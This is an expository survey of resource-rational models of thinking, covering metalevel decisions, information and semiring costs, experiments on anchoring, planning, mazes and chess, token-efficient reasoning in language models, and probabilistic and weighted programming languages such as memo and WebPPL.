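Solving a metalevel process exactly can be much harder than solving the original problem, so working systems approximate the solution. Icard describes a program by Russell and Wefald for the board game Othello that estimated the value of examining each position from past experience. It looked only one step ahead, and its estimates weren't coherent probabilities, yet its search was thirteen times as efficient as the standard method. Another program chooses one of three sorting algorithms based on the length of the list, and it sorts faster overall than any of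 the three used alone.

### Does information measure effort?

The theories so far take the cost of each computation as given. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, try to derive it from probabilities instead. They assume that the cost of moving an agent into a more definite state depends only on the probability of the new state given the old one, that costs add up when one change follows another, and that less probable changes cost more. It follows that the cost of reaching a state of probability *p* is −(log *p*)/β for some constant β.

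A gas molecule in a box serves as a physical model of deliberation. Pushing the molecule into a fraction *p* of the volume at constant temperature takes work proportional to −log *p*, so halving the volume twice takes twice the work of halving it once. If an agent moves from a default distribution over actions to a new one, the average extra work is the KL divergence between them divided by β. This gives the variational formula a second interpretation, in which the penalty is the work of deliberating.

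Economists reached a similar formula by studying attention. In rational inattention, introduced in *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003), an agent's actions can depend on what it observes only through a channel of limited capacity. Mutual information measures this capacity. It is the average KL divergence between the agent's distribution of actions in each situation and its overall distribution of actions. The theory explains why people respond slowly or erratically to freely available information. When the agent incurs a penalty for each unit of information, as in *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017), the best way to choose among a few options is random, and under fairly simple assumptions it has the same exponential form as the soft umbrella choice.

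The umbrella calculations give a first test of whether information increases in proportion to computing time. The rough calculation gives 0.21 bits of information about the weather in one minute, and the exact one gives 0.47 bits in five minutes. The exact calculation takes five times as long but gives only 2.2 times as much information. The two time penalties, 0.5 and 2.5 units, come to 2.4 and 5.3 units per bit, so no single penalty per bit fits both.

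The digits of π are a more extreme case. Someone who assigns equal probability to all ten possible values of a digit gains log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, by learning which is correct. The gain is the same for the tenth digit and the trillionth, though the trillionth takes vastly more computation. Likewise, the answer to a yes-or-no question gives at most one bit, even if the question is a satisfiability problem that would take a solver years.

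Information doesn't measure memory use either. Suppose a person has 30 independent yes-or-no readings, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Under one rule, the person takes the umbrella if the first reading is "yes". Under another, the person takes it if the number of "yes" readings is odd. Under either rule, the action carries exactly one bit of information about the readings. The first rule needs one step. The second needs about thirty steps and one stored bit if the person keeps track of whether the count so far is odd or even, or one step and a table of about a billion entries if the person looks up the answer.

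Ortega and Braun link β to effort by describing an agent that draws options at random and keeps the best so far. They argue that β plays the role of the number of draws, and they prove that the agent's choice rule and the rule with β become indistinguishable as β and the number of draws increase together. The theorem gives limited support for the link, because both rules choose the best option with certainty in the limit, so they would converge even if they had little in common before that point.

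If an agent draws between taking and leaving the umbrella with equal probability, it has a 0.999 chance of having found the better option after ten draws, and the information cost is 0.989 bits. Another ten draws double the time but add only 0.011 bits, because the information cost cannot exceed one bit. The information cost therefore rises with the number of draws, but far from proportionally. Ortega and Braun leave the relation between their information costs and the time and memory used by algorithms to future work.

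None of this counts against rational inattention as a theory of attention. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, justifies mutual information by its success in describing physical communication channels, and a person reading a screen of prices may well resemble such a channel. Mutual information is a poor choice of measure when the agent already has the information and still has to work out what follows from it.

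### Costs in a semiring

The times of successive steps in a computation add, and an agent that can reach the same result in several ways prefers the quickest. Addition and minimum are the two operations of the tropical semiring. If the agent can get today's weather either from a five-minute calculation or by finding an old notebook (one minute) and looking up the entry (another minute), the least time is min(5, 1 + 1) = 2 minutes. Peak memory needs a different semiring. If each step clears its workspace before the next begins, a run's peak memory is the maximum over its steps, and the best run has the smallest peak. Maximum distributes over minimum, so these two operations also satisfy the semiring axioms.

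Information costs also follow this pattern. Because they are negative logarithms of probabilities, they add along a sequence, and the costs of alternatives combine by log-sum-exp. With β = 1, for example, if two alternative outcomes each have a cost of 1, the cost of reaching either is only 0.31, because reaching either is more probable than reaching a particular one. As β goes to infinity, this rule also reduces to taking the minimum.

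In all these cases, the costs are weights that a modeller assigns to steps. They do not measure the work of evaluating the formula itself, since the long and short methods for the weather chain take different amounts of work but return the same number. No semiring could distinguish the two methods by including the number of operations in its values, because the distributive law requires its two sides to be equal even when one takes less work to evaluate.

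A semantics is a rule that assigns meanings to programs. Any semantics that records only answers gives the same meaning to two programs with the same answers, so we can't work out from that meaning which program is faster. Bounded optimality depends on that difference in speed. A language for resource-rational models therefore has to record the computational resources programs use as well as their answers, and a compiler's rewrite of a program is not necessarily harmless just because it preserves the answers.

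Even with costs recorded, choosing a program means averaging each program's payoff over the weather, subtracting its cost, and then maximising over programs. A metalevel process alternates between averaging over the possible results of a computation and maximising over which computation to run. The restriction on the order of averaging and maximising therefore applies to this mode too, and a single semiring can't express it.

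Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, avoid the problem by making mental limits part of the model. Their decision processes are networks of causes and effects that a modeller can join or take apart. The standard framework for decisions under partial information assumes that an agent updates its beliefs rationally. Theirs instead lets the modeller represent how memories form and what resources are needed to store them. For now it covers one agent at a time, and the modeller has to specify those resource requirements.

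### Deciding how to decide

The tropical minimum finds the run with the lowest total weight but doesn't count the computation a real agent needs to compare the runs. If the agent first decides whether the comparison is worthwhile, that decision also takes computation, and so on without end. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described this regress in 1949, arguing that if acting intelligently always required intelligent reflection beforehand, no one could ever begin. Horvitz concedes in a footnote that something has to limit the effort spent on reasoning about reasoning.

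Maximising utility subject to a limit on computation is generally harder than maximising it without a limit. Paradoxically, as Ortega and Braun point out, an agent that explicitly solved the limited problem would have to do more work than a perfectly rational one. They conclude that a bounded agent must not reason about its own limits. It searches until its resources run out, and only an outside observer describes the result as an optimum.

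In Russell and Subramanian's account, the designer does the optimisation once, in advance, and the agent just runs the resulting program. Suppose that working out which umbrella calculation to use takes effort equivalent to 20 units, far more than any one morning's decision could justify. The resulting habit gains 2.45 units each morning, so by the ninth morning the total gain exceeds the effort. This is similar to the position of the person who couldn't know that a calculation was worth 6.5 units without doing it. A rule based on many similar decisions can be sensible even though no single decision would justify finding it.

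Lieder and Griffiths give the same answer for people, with evolution, childhood development and learning in place of the designer. On their account, people almost never solve the equation for *h*\*, because they already have a simple rule that does well. Lieder and Griffiths accept that evolution, development and learning are limited too, so people's rules should be only approximately optimal. This answers the regress but weakens the prediction. Learning can tune a rule for situations that recur, but there is much less reason to expect a good rule for a decision unlike any before it.

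Icard's proposal allows for deliberate thought about unfamiliar problems. The agent has a monitor that uses little computation and selects either thinking or acting, based on rough cues such as how much is at stake and how much time is left. These cues can come from learning. If the choice is to think, the agent may take up any question, including how best to think about the problem, and then the monitor runs again. The agent can reason about its reasoning at as many levels as it likes, but the monitor works like a reflex, without deliberation, so the series of levels always has a starting point. Icard presents this as a plausible design and leaves open how well such agents would perform.

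These replies show how a bounded agent can get started, but they leave open what it ought to do when it could follow the best policy in a metalevel process but has no feasible way of discovering it. Icard compares this to a person in a maze who is physically able to walk straight to the exit but doesn't know the route. A designer who knows the route can build it into the program, and a critic can point it out afterwards, which may help next time. But it is useless to tell the person in the maze to take the shortest path. A rule such as "try the leftmost path first and go back when it fails" is better.

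## Tests of resource-rational models on people and language models

A resource-rational model predicts how a person's thinking should change when thinking takes more resources or becomes more useful. Experimenters can test this prediction by changing either factor and observing what people do. Researchers have tested people this way in estimation, route planning and chess, and have begun to run such tests on language models.

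### Why estimates stay close to a first guess

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for an exact estimate. The estimates were too close to the number on the wheel, an effect psychologists call the anchoring bias.

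Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, explain anchoring, the bias of estimates towards a starting value, as a sampling process that stops early. A standard way to approximate a complicated probability distribution is to take a long random walk that spends most of its time at probable values. The early part of the walk, called burn-in, depends heavily on the starting point, so statisticians usually discard it. If every step takes time, a mind may do better to stop during burn-in and accept a bias towards its starting point. This model combines probability with limited computation and uses optimisation to choose the number of steps.

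A simplified example shows the trade-off between accuracy and time. Suppose a person's first guess is 10 minutes from the best answer, each minute of error loses 10 points, and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining distance. The first adjustment saves 20 points, the second 16, the third 12.8, the fourth 10.2 and the fifth 8.2. If the time for each adjustment reduces the score by 9 points, the person should stop after four, 4.1 minutes from the best answer. If it reduces the score by 4.5 points, the person should stop after seven, 2.1 minutes away.

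Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this on online participants, who saw ten earlier departures of a commuter's bus and then predicted when it would leave. Each prediction earned up to 100 points. Depending on the round, participants lost 30 points per second, 10 points per unit of error, both, or neither. In the first experiment (24 participants analysed), people could start from their own first guess. The second (43 participants) supplied an anchor by first asking whether the commuter would leave before or after a certain time. The table shows how far the average estimate moved from the anchor towards the true departure time.

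| Penalty | Own anchor | Supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Error only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

People adjusted more when errors were heavily penalised and less when taking time was, as the model predicts. The second column is evidence against an older theory that people adjust only from anchors they produce themselves. A companion paper, *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, uses the same kind of model to explain ten known anchoring effects.

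The percentages are weaker evidence than the differences between them. Departure times were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster's predictions would have varied less than the true times and scored below 100%. The "time only" row also fits the theory poorly. Errors carried no penalty in those rounds, so the best policy was to answer at once, yet people still moved about a fifth to a quarter of the way. They may care about accuracy for its own sake, which the model did not include. With only two levels of each penalty, Lieder and colleagues could not tell a gradual trade-off from a switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

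### Choosing what to think about

Planning requires choosing what to think about as well as when to stop. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a model of planning as a metalevel decision process, like the one that determined when to stop repeating the rough umbrella calculation. The model's developers tested it by making each step of thought visible as a mouse click.

In the first experiment, 95 participants moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web. Each circle in the web hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, with all four values equally likely. Clicking a circle revealed its value but caused a three-second delay. Participants could click only circles next to the start or next to one they had already clicked, and they could stop clicking and move at any time.

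The optimal policy maximises the expected score minus a fixed penalty per click, whose size is its main free parameter. The experimenters compared it with a policy that evaluates each click as if it were the last, and with 48 heuristic models. Each heuristic model used one of three search orders: nearest circles first, one complete path at a time, or the most promising path first. Each also used some combination of four rules for limiting the search, such as stopping once it found a good enough path.

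On average, participants scored 0.92 points less than the best possible result for their number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have earned. Across all participants, the optimal policy predicted the clicks better than any heuristic. For individual participants, the optimal policy was the best model for 45 people, a most-promising-first model for 41, and some other model for 9. The near tie is unsurprising because searching the most promising path first is close to optimal in this web.

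A second experiment, with 298 participants, varied where the large gains and losses could be. When they were all in the first circle of each path, the best strategy was to check every first circle. When they were all in the last circle, the best strategy was to follow one path to its end. When they could be anywhere, the best strategy was again to follow the most promising path. People's search order shifted to match the best strategy in all three cases, but in the third, a heuristic predicted their clicks better than the optimal policy did.

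The third experiment let 291 participants click any circle. When the largest values were at the ends of the paths, most people clicked an end circle first. When values were equally variable everywhere, 92.4% of clicks followed a path forwards, compared with 75.5% under the optimal policy. In the fourth experiment, 93 participants planned road trips by looking up hotel prices. The optimal policy predicted their searches best only after the experimenters added a preference for searching forwards. The model combines probability, optimisation and limited computation, but people seem to have a habit or a constraint that it left out.

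### Simplified maps of a maze

A planner can also save effort by leaving things out of the problem. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, give a formula for which obstacles in a maze are worth representing:

> value of a representation = utility of the resulting plan in the real maze − number of obstacles represented

Suppose a planner loses 1 point for each step it takes and 1 point for each obstacle it represents. If overlooking an obstacle would add four steps to the journey, representing it saves a net 3 points. Representing an obstacle that no sensible route comes near saves no steps, so the planner should ignore it.

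This model combines optimisation and limited computation with a simple kind of logic. Each obstacle is a constraint that forbids some moves, and the model multiplies the obstacles' effects. If an effect is 1 for a permitted move and 0 for a forbidden one, multiplication is the same as "and", so a move is permitted only if every obstacle permits it. Probability matters less because participants can see the whole maze.

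In the first experiment, 161 people each completed 12 mazes with seven obstacles and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They generally gave higher ratings to obstacles that the model represented. These ratings might simply reflect memory of what people passed on the way, so Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles affected the choice of route but lay far from the best path. After each maze, 78 participants saw two obstacles and chose which one had been in the maze. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

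Ho and colleagues used two control groups to help rule out other explanations. In one, 88 people saw the same patterns without planning a route, and in the other, 80 people followed a trail of breadcrumbs through the mazes. The model still helped predict the planners' memories after the researchers allowed for what these groups remembered. They also compared it with ten other predictors, including heuristic search and distance from the goal. On each of nine measures, removing their model from the combined analysis caused the largest or second-largest drop in fit.

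A fitted version of the model, which lets planners revise their representation as they go, explained 30% to 87% of the variation between obstacles, depending on the measure. This is good evidence about what people represent, but it does not explain how they find a good simplification without first examining everything they leave out. Ho and colleagues leave that question to later work.

### Thinking time in online chess

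Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, examined over 12 million online games rather than laboratory tasks, which are short and unfamiliar. To estimate what further thought was worth in each position, they ran the chess program Stockfish twice, to depth 1 and to depth 15. If the deep search estimates that the shallow search's move wins 55% of the time and that its own move wins 70% of the time, further thought is worth 15 percentage points. If both searches pick the same move, further thought is worth nothing.

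Russek and colleagues found that chess players spent longer on positions where deeper search was more useful. The relationship was stronger in better players, and stronger still when the usefulness of search was estimated using only information available to the player before the choice. Many theories equate the cost of time with the average rate of reward, but this doesn't suit chess, where the aim is to win before the clock runs out. The researchers instead measured the cost of time to players, and a simple model using that measurement reproduced the general pattern.

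The chess model assumes that the player chooses the best move and that the opponent gives the reply that is worst for the player. It also accounts for limited computation and the player's uncertainty about what further search will find. However, the evidence is observational, so a rule such as "think longer when the position looks complicated" might produce much the same pattern. Players could also think longer when it helps without thinking for the optimal time. An economist who analysed millions of moves on the chess site Lichess concluded that players adjust their attention less than a rationally inattentive agent would.

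### Reasoning length in language models

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, asked whether such models adapt their reasoning to the difficulty of a problem without being trained to save computation. They gave 3,000 logic puzzles to two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Thinking, and to their ordinary counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct. Each puzzle listed between 3 and 16 variables and the results of several trials. The model was given the logical rule, such as "A and B", and had to work out which two variables it applied to.

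One strategy is to test each pair of variables against all the trials. Another is to go through the trials one at a time and eliminate the pairs that don't fit. With 16 variables there are 120 pairs. Suppose a trial has a positive result and eight of the variables are true. If the rule is "A and B", both variables must be among those eight, which leaves 28 pairs. If the rule is "exactly one of A and B", one must be true and the other false, which leaves 64. So elimination narrows the search faster when the rule is "A and B".

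As the number of variables grew, the models shifted from testing pairs to elimination, but they shifted less for "exactly one" rules, and the Qwen models hardly shifted at all. The models also reasoned for longer on puzzles with more variables or trials. DeepSeek-R1 remained almost perfectly accurate. DeepSeek-V3 got worse on the "exactly one" rules, and its accuracy collapsed when it had to answer without reasoning first.

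Hu and colleagues' conclusion that resource rationality emerges from longer reasoning itself is too strong. Any fixed procedure takes longer on a larger puzzle, so greater length need not reflect a decision about how much to think. The change of strategy is more interesting, but the best statistical model of it had a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Another language model classified the strategies and agreed with human labels 86% of the time. Hu and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that long reasoning makes up for a limited ability to keep track of intermediate results. The study combines logic with limited computation, but it never varied the penalty for each token (a short piece of text) or the reward for a correct answer.

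Training can include that cost explicitly. Oh and Gobet describe a 2024 method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a chain of reasoning as follows:

> reward = log(probability of the correct answer with the reasoning) − log(probability without it) − γ × number of tokens

Here γ is the penalty per token. With γ at 0.001, a chain of 500 tokens that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 scores log 4 − 0.5, or about 0.89. A chain of 50 tokens that raises it from 0.95 to 0.99 scores about 0.04 − 0.05, which is slightly negative, so the model would do better to answer directly. Models trained this way wrote shorter chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems. The formula is a version of the value of computation, and the result shows a model can learn to follow it when the reward includes the penalty.

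Generating more tokens does not always help a language model. Oh and Gobet cite a 2025 finding that models which commit early to a poor approach seldom recover, which lowers accuracy by roughly 20%. They propose a monitor that assesses the problem before the model starts to reason, but they have not tested it.

### Free costs and unknown constraints

Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* that any policy is optimal under some cost function, if the modeller is free enough in choosing one. Finding a cost function that fits someone's behaviour therefore need not explain it. For example, someone who always leaves the umbrella at home gives up 6.5 units on average, but leaving it is the best choice if the nuisance of carrying it is counted as a loss of 7 units.

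The best reply is to set the costs independently of the behaviour under study. The bus experiments imposed the costs, and the chess study measured them. In the spider experiments, researchers estimated each person's cost per click from some rounds and tested the model on the others. The heuristic models had between three and nine free parameters, so the optimal policy's better fit did not come from greater flexibility. The reply works less well for constraints that modellers add after a prediction fails, such as the preference for searching forwards.

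A related worry is that nobody has a good list of the mind's limits. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, accept that most findings fit many possible mechanisms, even within one theory of the mind's machinery. One of the 25 commentaries on the paper is titled "Uncovering cognitive constraints is the bottleneck in resource-rational analysis". Lieder and Griffiths treat a failed prediction as a clue to a missing constraint. But the clicks alone don't show why people prefer to search forwards. Imagining the effects of an action might be easier than working out what could have led to an outcome, or searching forwards might be a habit from everyday life, where people often can't see the possible destinations in advance.

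Independent evidence about the mind's limits can help test resource-rational models. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* adds features of spatial attention to the maze model, so an obstacle's position matters as well as its usefulness. Memory needs similar work, because the opened circles in the spider experiments stayed on the screen. The results therefore don't show how well people plan when they have to remember what they have already considered.

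### Intractable strategies and fixed representations

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij has argued that theories of the mind should not assume that people solve problems requiring an unrealistic amount of computation. Lieder and Griffiths use this argument against older rational models, but it also applies to their own, since finding the best strategy for a limited mind may be intractable too. Davis's *Rational representations of uncertainty* cites a 2011 result by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij that for many problems of statistical inference, even finding an approximate answer of fixed accuracy is intractable in general.

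Lieder and Griffiths leave the search to evolution and learning, but the difficulty remains because neither can solve every case of an intractable problem. A better reply is that intractability results concern the worst case, and the problems people face may have structure that makes them easier, as the weather chain did. Davis recommends parameterised complexity theory, the study of which features of a problem make it hard.

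This reply does not yet explain how people find good strategies. The first spider task had over four billion possible metalevel states, yet people planned well within a session of about 20 minutes. The obvious shortcut of judging each click as if it were the last generally earned less and predicted people's clicks poorly. The experimenters say the mechanisms behind such rapid learning are still not well understood.

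Davis's main objection is that resource-rational models usually take a person's representation of a problem as given and optimise only the procedure that works on it. The best procedure depends on the representation, as in the earlier choice between tracking odd or even and using a huge table, so a modeller should choose the two together.

The maze study partly answers this objection, because its formula optimises the representation itself, but only for one maze at a time. Davis points out that people meet many different tasks without knowing which will come next, and cannot prepare a separate representation for each. A representation that is slightly worse for each task than one built for it may therefore be the best overall.

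### Likelihoods and decisive tests

Lieder and Griffiths define the best heuristic, but their definition does not determine how probable each response is when people make mistakes. Ostwald and colleagues class Lieder and Griffiths's article with high-level reviews that offer little concrete guidance on method, and they recommend writing separate models of the task, the agent, and how observed actions can differ from the agent's decisions. Together these models give a likelihood, the probability of the observed actions under the theory.

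Suppose one theory correctly predicts a person's umbrella choice on 18 of 20 mornings and another on 14. With the best-fitting error rates of 10% and 30%, the choices are about 300 times as probable under the first theory. This objection is the easiest to answer, since answering it only requires an addition to the method. The spider experiments already compared likelihoods on rounds not used for fitting.

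Comparing likelihoods can't distinguish theories that make identical predictions. Ostwald and colleagues show that in a simple learning task with two options and unknown chances of reward, an ideal Bayesian learner makes the same choices as an agent that corrects its estimate by a varying amount after each error. That task could not show whether people were computing probabilities or following the simpler rule, however many took part.

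The same difficulty arises when researchers compare a resource-rational theory with a list of heuristics. After the fact, they can usually find a heuristic on the list that fits. The list makes no prediction about a new situation without a rule for choosing among the heuristics. The obvious rule is to choose the one that gives the best result for the effort, which is the resource-rational theory again. The theory gains distinctive support when it predicts in advance where people will change strategy, using penalties for effort that the experimenter has imposed or measured elsewhere. The second spider experiment came close, because the search order changed with the position of the large rewards. A better test would use a problem whose best strategy is not on any existing list.

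The umbrella calculations give exact predictions that an experimenter could test. As the price of a minute rose, the best choice changed from the exact calculation to the rough one at about 0.39 units, and to no calculation at 2.95. An experimenter could set a series of prices and see where people switch. Switches near both numbers would support the resource-rational account. If people kept to one method at every price, even after practice with feedback, that would count against the account, and adding a new cost to explain the result would raise the flexibility objection again. With a language model, the experimenter could use the same puzzle, vary the price of a token and the reward for a correct answer, and check whether the model stops reasoning when another step is no longer worth its price.

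## Programming languages that combine the four

According to Mineault and colleagues, researchers modelling a new task must either force it into an existing template, losing some of its structure, or write a new specification, algorithms and analysis tools from scratch. The language they propose, with constructs for all four modes of reasoning, is meant to avoid both problems. They also call for reasoning operations that can be nested, so that a model of how someone plans could become part of a model of how an observer infers that person's goals.

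The roadmap doesn't define these constructs, but the umbrella calculations suggest four requirements:

- Nesting: a program can put an average inside a maximum, a maximum inside an average, or one reasoner inside another. In the umbrella problem, the first order gives −3.5 and the second gives 1.
- Scope: a program makes clear which variables an operation affects and who knows their values. Without this, choosing an action can change the chance of rain, as it did when the planner conditioned on success.
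- Cost-aware meaning: the meaning of a program includes the computation it uses as well as its answer.
- Exchangeable solvers: a user can change the method of solution without rewriting the model. This matters because replacing one addition with another can turn an easy problem into a hard one.

### Queries inside queries

Church, a 2008 language based on Lisp, and WebPPL, a later one based on JavaScript, have three main operations. Sampling draws a random value, such as rain with probability 0.1. Conditioning discards or reweights the runs of the program that conflict with an observation. A query takes code that samples and conditions, and returns the probability of each result. Since a query is an ordinary expression, it can appear inside another query.

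Suppose someone in a windowless office sees a colleague arrive with an umbrella and wonders whether it is raining. The colleague looked at the sky before leaving home, and dark clouds again appear on 80% of rainy mornings and 20% of dry ones. The inner query represents the colleague, who conditions on the sky and chooses whether to take an umbrella. The outer query represents the observer, who conditions on the umbrella. If the colleague always makes the better choice, seeing the umbrella raises the observer's probability of rain from 10% to 31%. If the colleague chooses softly, with an inverse temperature of 0.1, the probability rises only to 15%, because the colleague then often carries an umbrella under a clear sky.

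These languages satisfy the nesting requirement, but they leave the programmer to set the scope. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake that even experienced probabilistic programmers make. In the example, Zoe wants to meet Ali, who has gone to one of several bars, but she doesn't know which. WebPPL's "factor" statement multiplies the weight of a run by the exponential of a number. The mistake is to draw a bar for Ali, draw a bar for Zoe, and apply a factor of 10 if the two bars match.

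Suppose Ali goes to the nearer of two bars with probability 0.73. Zoe's expected utility is 7.3 if she goes to the nearer bar and 2.7 if she goes to the other. With an inverse temperature of 1, she should choose the nearer bar 99% of the time and meet Ali 73% of the time. In the tempting program, she chooses the nearer bar only 73% of the time, but they meet in more than 99.99% of runs. The factor gives more weight to runs in which they choose the same bar, so Zoe's choice follows Ali's as if she could see where he was. The umbrella planner was too optimistic for the same reason.

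A correct WebPPL program puts Zoe's beliefs about Ali in a separate query and applies the factor to her expected utility. But WebPPL represents Zoe's choice and the things she is unsure about as random variables, with no way to mark which is which, so it runs both programs without reporting an error.

### Making the mistake impossible to write

*A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents memo, a language that marks the difference. According to MIT, memo grew out of researchers' frustration with how hard such models were to build. Every choice in memo belongs to a named agent. The keywords "chooses", "observes" and "thinks" correspond roughly to sampling, conditioning and nested queries. What an agent thinks is written as a small memo model, so models can nest to any depth, as in "Zoe thinks Ali thinks Zoe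 thinks".

If Zoe's utility depends on Ali's bar and she doesn't know which bar that is, the programmer has to write an expectation around the utility, or the compiler reports an error. The umbrella problem works the same way if the weather is treated as an agent that chooses rain with probability 0.1. With an inverse temperature of 0.1, the person takes the umbrella with probability 0.657, as the free-energy agent did. Leaving out the expectation produces an error message instead of the misleading 0.476.

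Chandra and colleagues make a larger claim, that memo is a model of the ordinary adult theory of mind. Any general-purpose language can express the same calculations, so they say the theory lies in what memo forbids. They also describe a reduced version of the language to model a three-year-old who can't yet represent false beliefs. The idea is useful for language design whether or not it is right about minds. A compiler for resource-rational models could similarly reject any model in which an agent uses the result of a calculation before the model has accounted for the computation required.

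memo has one main way of solving a model, which is to list every possibility in large tables and process the tables in parallel on a graphics chip. The *memo* documentation reports speedups of 3,000 times or more over earlier code. The *memo* package page gives the example of a planner for partly hidden environments, which takes 15 lines and runs as fast as a hand-optimised program of 200. The drawback is that every variable must have finitely many values. The documentation directs users who need other methods of inference to Gen, another probabilistic language.

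### Weighted programs

Probabilistic programs attach probabilities to their branches. *Weighted Programming* (Batz, Gallus and colleagues, 2022) also allows other weights, including the elements of any suitable semiring. It adds two statements to an ordinary language with assignments, conditions and loops. Branching, written ⊕, follows two pieces of code and combines their results using the semiring's addition. Weighing, written ⊗, multiplies the weight of the current run by a given value.

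Their main example is ski rental. Someone is going skiing for *n* days and owns no skis. Each morning they can rent a pair for 1 euro or buy a pair for *y* euros and never pay again. In slightly simplified notation, the program is:

```
while n > 0:
    n := n − 1
    { ⊗ 1 }  ⊕  { ⊗ y ; n := 0 }
```

The left branch rents, while the right branch buys and sets *n* to 0 because there is nothing more to pay. In the tropical semiring, ⊕ is the minimum and ⊗ is addition, so the program's value is the total cost of the cheapest run.

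Batz and colleagues calculate this value by working backwards. In the 1970s Edsger Dijkstra introduced weakest preconditions, which start from a condition that should hold at the end of a program and find the starting states that lead to it. The weakest preweighting does the same with weights. It starts from a function *f*, which gives each final state a value, and pushes *f* back through one statement at a time:

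| Statement | Value before it, if *f* is the value after it |
|---|---|
| *x* := *E* | *f* with *E* in place of *x* |
| *C*₁ ; *C*₂ | push *f* back through *C*₂, then push the result back through *C*₁ |
| ⊗ *a* | *a* ⊗ *f* |
| {*C*₁} ⊕ {*C*₂} | (*f* pushed back through *C*₁) ⊕ (*f* pushed back through *C*₂) |
| if *b* then *C*₁ else *C*₂ | the result for *C*₁ where *b* is true, and for *C*₂ where it is false |
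| while *b* do *C* | the least *X* that equals *f* where *b* is false, and *X* pushed back through *C* where *b* is true |

For ski rental, *f* is 0, because nothing remains to pay after the trip. Let *V*(*n*) be the value with *n* days left. Then *V*(0) = 0, and for longer trips the rules give

> *V*(*n*) = min(1 + *V*(*n* − 1), *y*)

If skis cost 10 euros, the values for trips of one, two and three days are 1, 2 and 3, and they keep rising to 10 at ten days, then stay there. This suggests that *V*(*n*) is the smaller of *n* and *y*. Substituting this guess into the right-hand side checks it for every *n*, giving min(1 + min(*n* − 1, *y*), *y*), which simplifies to min(*n*, *y*). A function that this substitution leaves unchanged is an invariant of the loop. Since the loop always ends, only one function has this property, so the guess is correct.

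The same program can be used to answer other questions. For a 20-day trip with 10-euro skis, replacing the minimum with a maximum gives 29, the cost of renting for 19 days and buying on the last. Setting every weight to 1 and using ordinary arithmetic gives 21, the number of possible plans. Batz and colleagues also use a counting program to prove that the number of *n*-bit strings without two 1s in a row is a Fibonacci number.

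### The skier who doesn't know how long the trip is

The program finds the best plan separately for each *n*, so its value assumes that the skier knows *n*. A skier who doesn't know *n* needs a rule for deciding each day whether to rent or buy. Batz and colleagues write the best deterministic rule as a second program, in which the skier rents for *y* − 1 days and then buys. With *y* = 10, the skier rents for nine days and buys on the tenth, so a trip of ten days or more costs 19 euros instead of 10.

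In general, a skier who follows the rule never pays more than 2 − 1/*y* times what the informed skier pays. Buying earlier or later has a worse worst case. A skier who buys on the fifth day of a trip that ends that day spends 14 euros instead of 5, and one who waits until the fifteenth day spends 24 instead of 10.

Guarding against the worst case requires no probabilities, but if the skier does have them, the averaging problem returns. Suppose the trip is equally likely to last 4 days or 20. A skier who knows the length spends 4 or 10 euros, an average of 7. A skier who doesn't does best by renting for four days and buying on the fifth, which costs 4 or 14 euros, an average of 9. Finding that lowest average requires a minimum over rules with an average inside it, and the original language has only one ⊕.

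*Towards a Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Weighted Programming* (Ahrens, Rode and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction in a language for checking weighted programs. The language has three kinds of branching, which combine two values by adding them with the semiring's own addition, taking the larger or taking the smaller. With probabilities as weights, a program can therefore both average and maximise. Values can't be negative in this setting, so we add 100 to each umbrella payoff. If the program chooses whether to take the umbrella and then draws the weather, its value is the larger of 96.5 and 90. If it draws the weather first, its value is 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 100 = 101. Subtracting 100 gives −3.5 and 1, the same two values as before.

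In this language, the order of the statements determines what the person knows. A choice can depend on everything drawn above it, so a modeller who wants to hide the weather from the person has to draw it after the choice. In DAPPL, a choice can't depend on the weather even when the weather is drawn on an earlier line.

### Counting steps with weights

Weights can also make a program's meaning depend on its running time. If a modeller puts "⊗ 1" inside a loop and uses a semiring in which ⊕ is the maximum and ⊗ is addition, the value is the largest number of times the loop can run. In one of Batz and colleagues' examples, each pass through the loop either lowers *x* by 1 and raises *y* by 1, or lowers *y* by 1, and the loop stops when either reaches 0. For positive starting values of *x* and *y*, the maximum number of passes is 2(*x* − 1) + *y*. When *x* = 2 and *y* = 1, this is three.

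Two programs that give the same answer at different speeds can therefore have different meanings. But the modeller has to place the weights correctly, and the weights don't include the work of calculating the program's value, which for ski rental could take *n* steps or a single comparison.

The ordinary preweighting counts only runs that finish, but Batz and colleagues also define a liberal version that includes runs that never do. In their example, a loop can either stop with a penalty of 5 or repeat with no penalty. The ordinary value is 5, and the liberal value is 0 because looping forever incurs no penalty. In a model of deliberation, an agent with no penalty for thinking would likewise do best, by the liberal measure, to think forever and never act.

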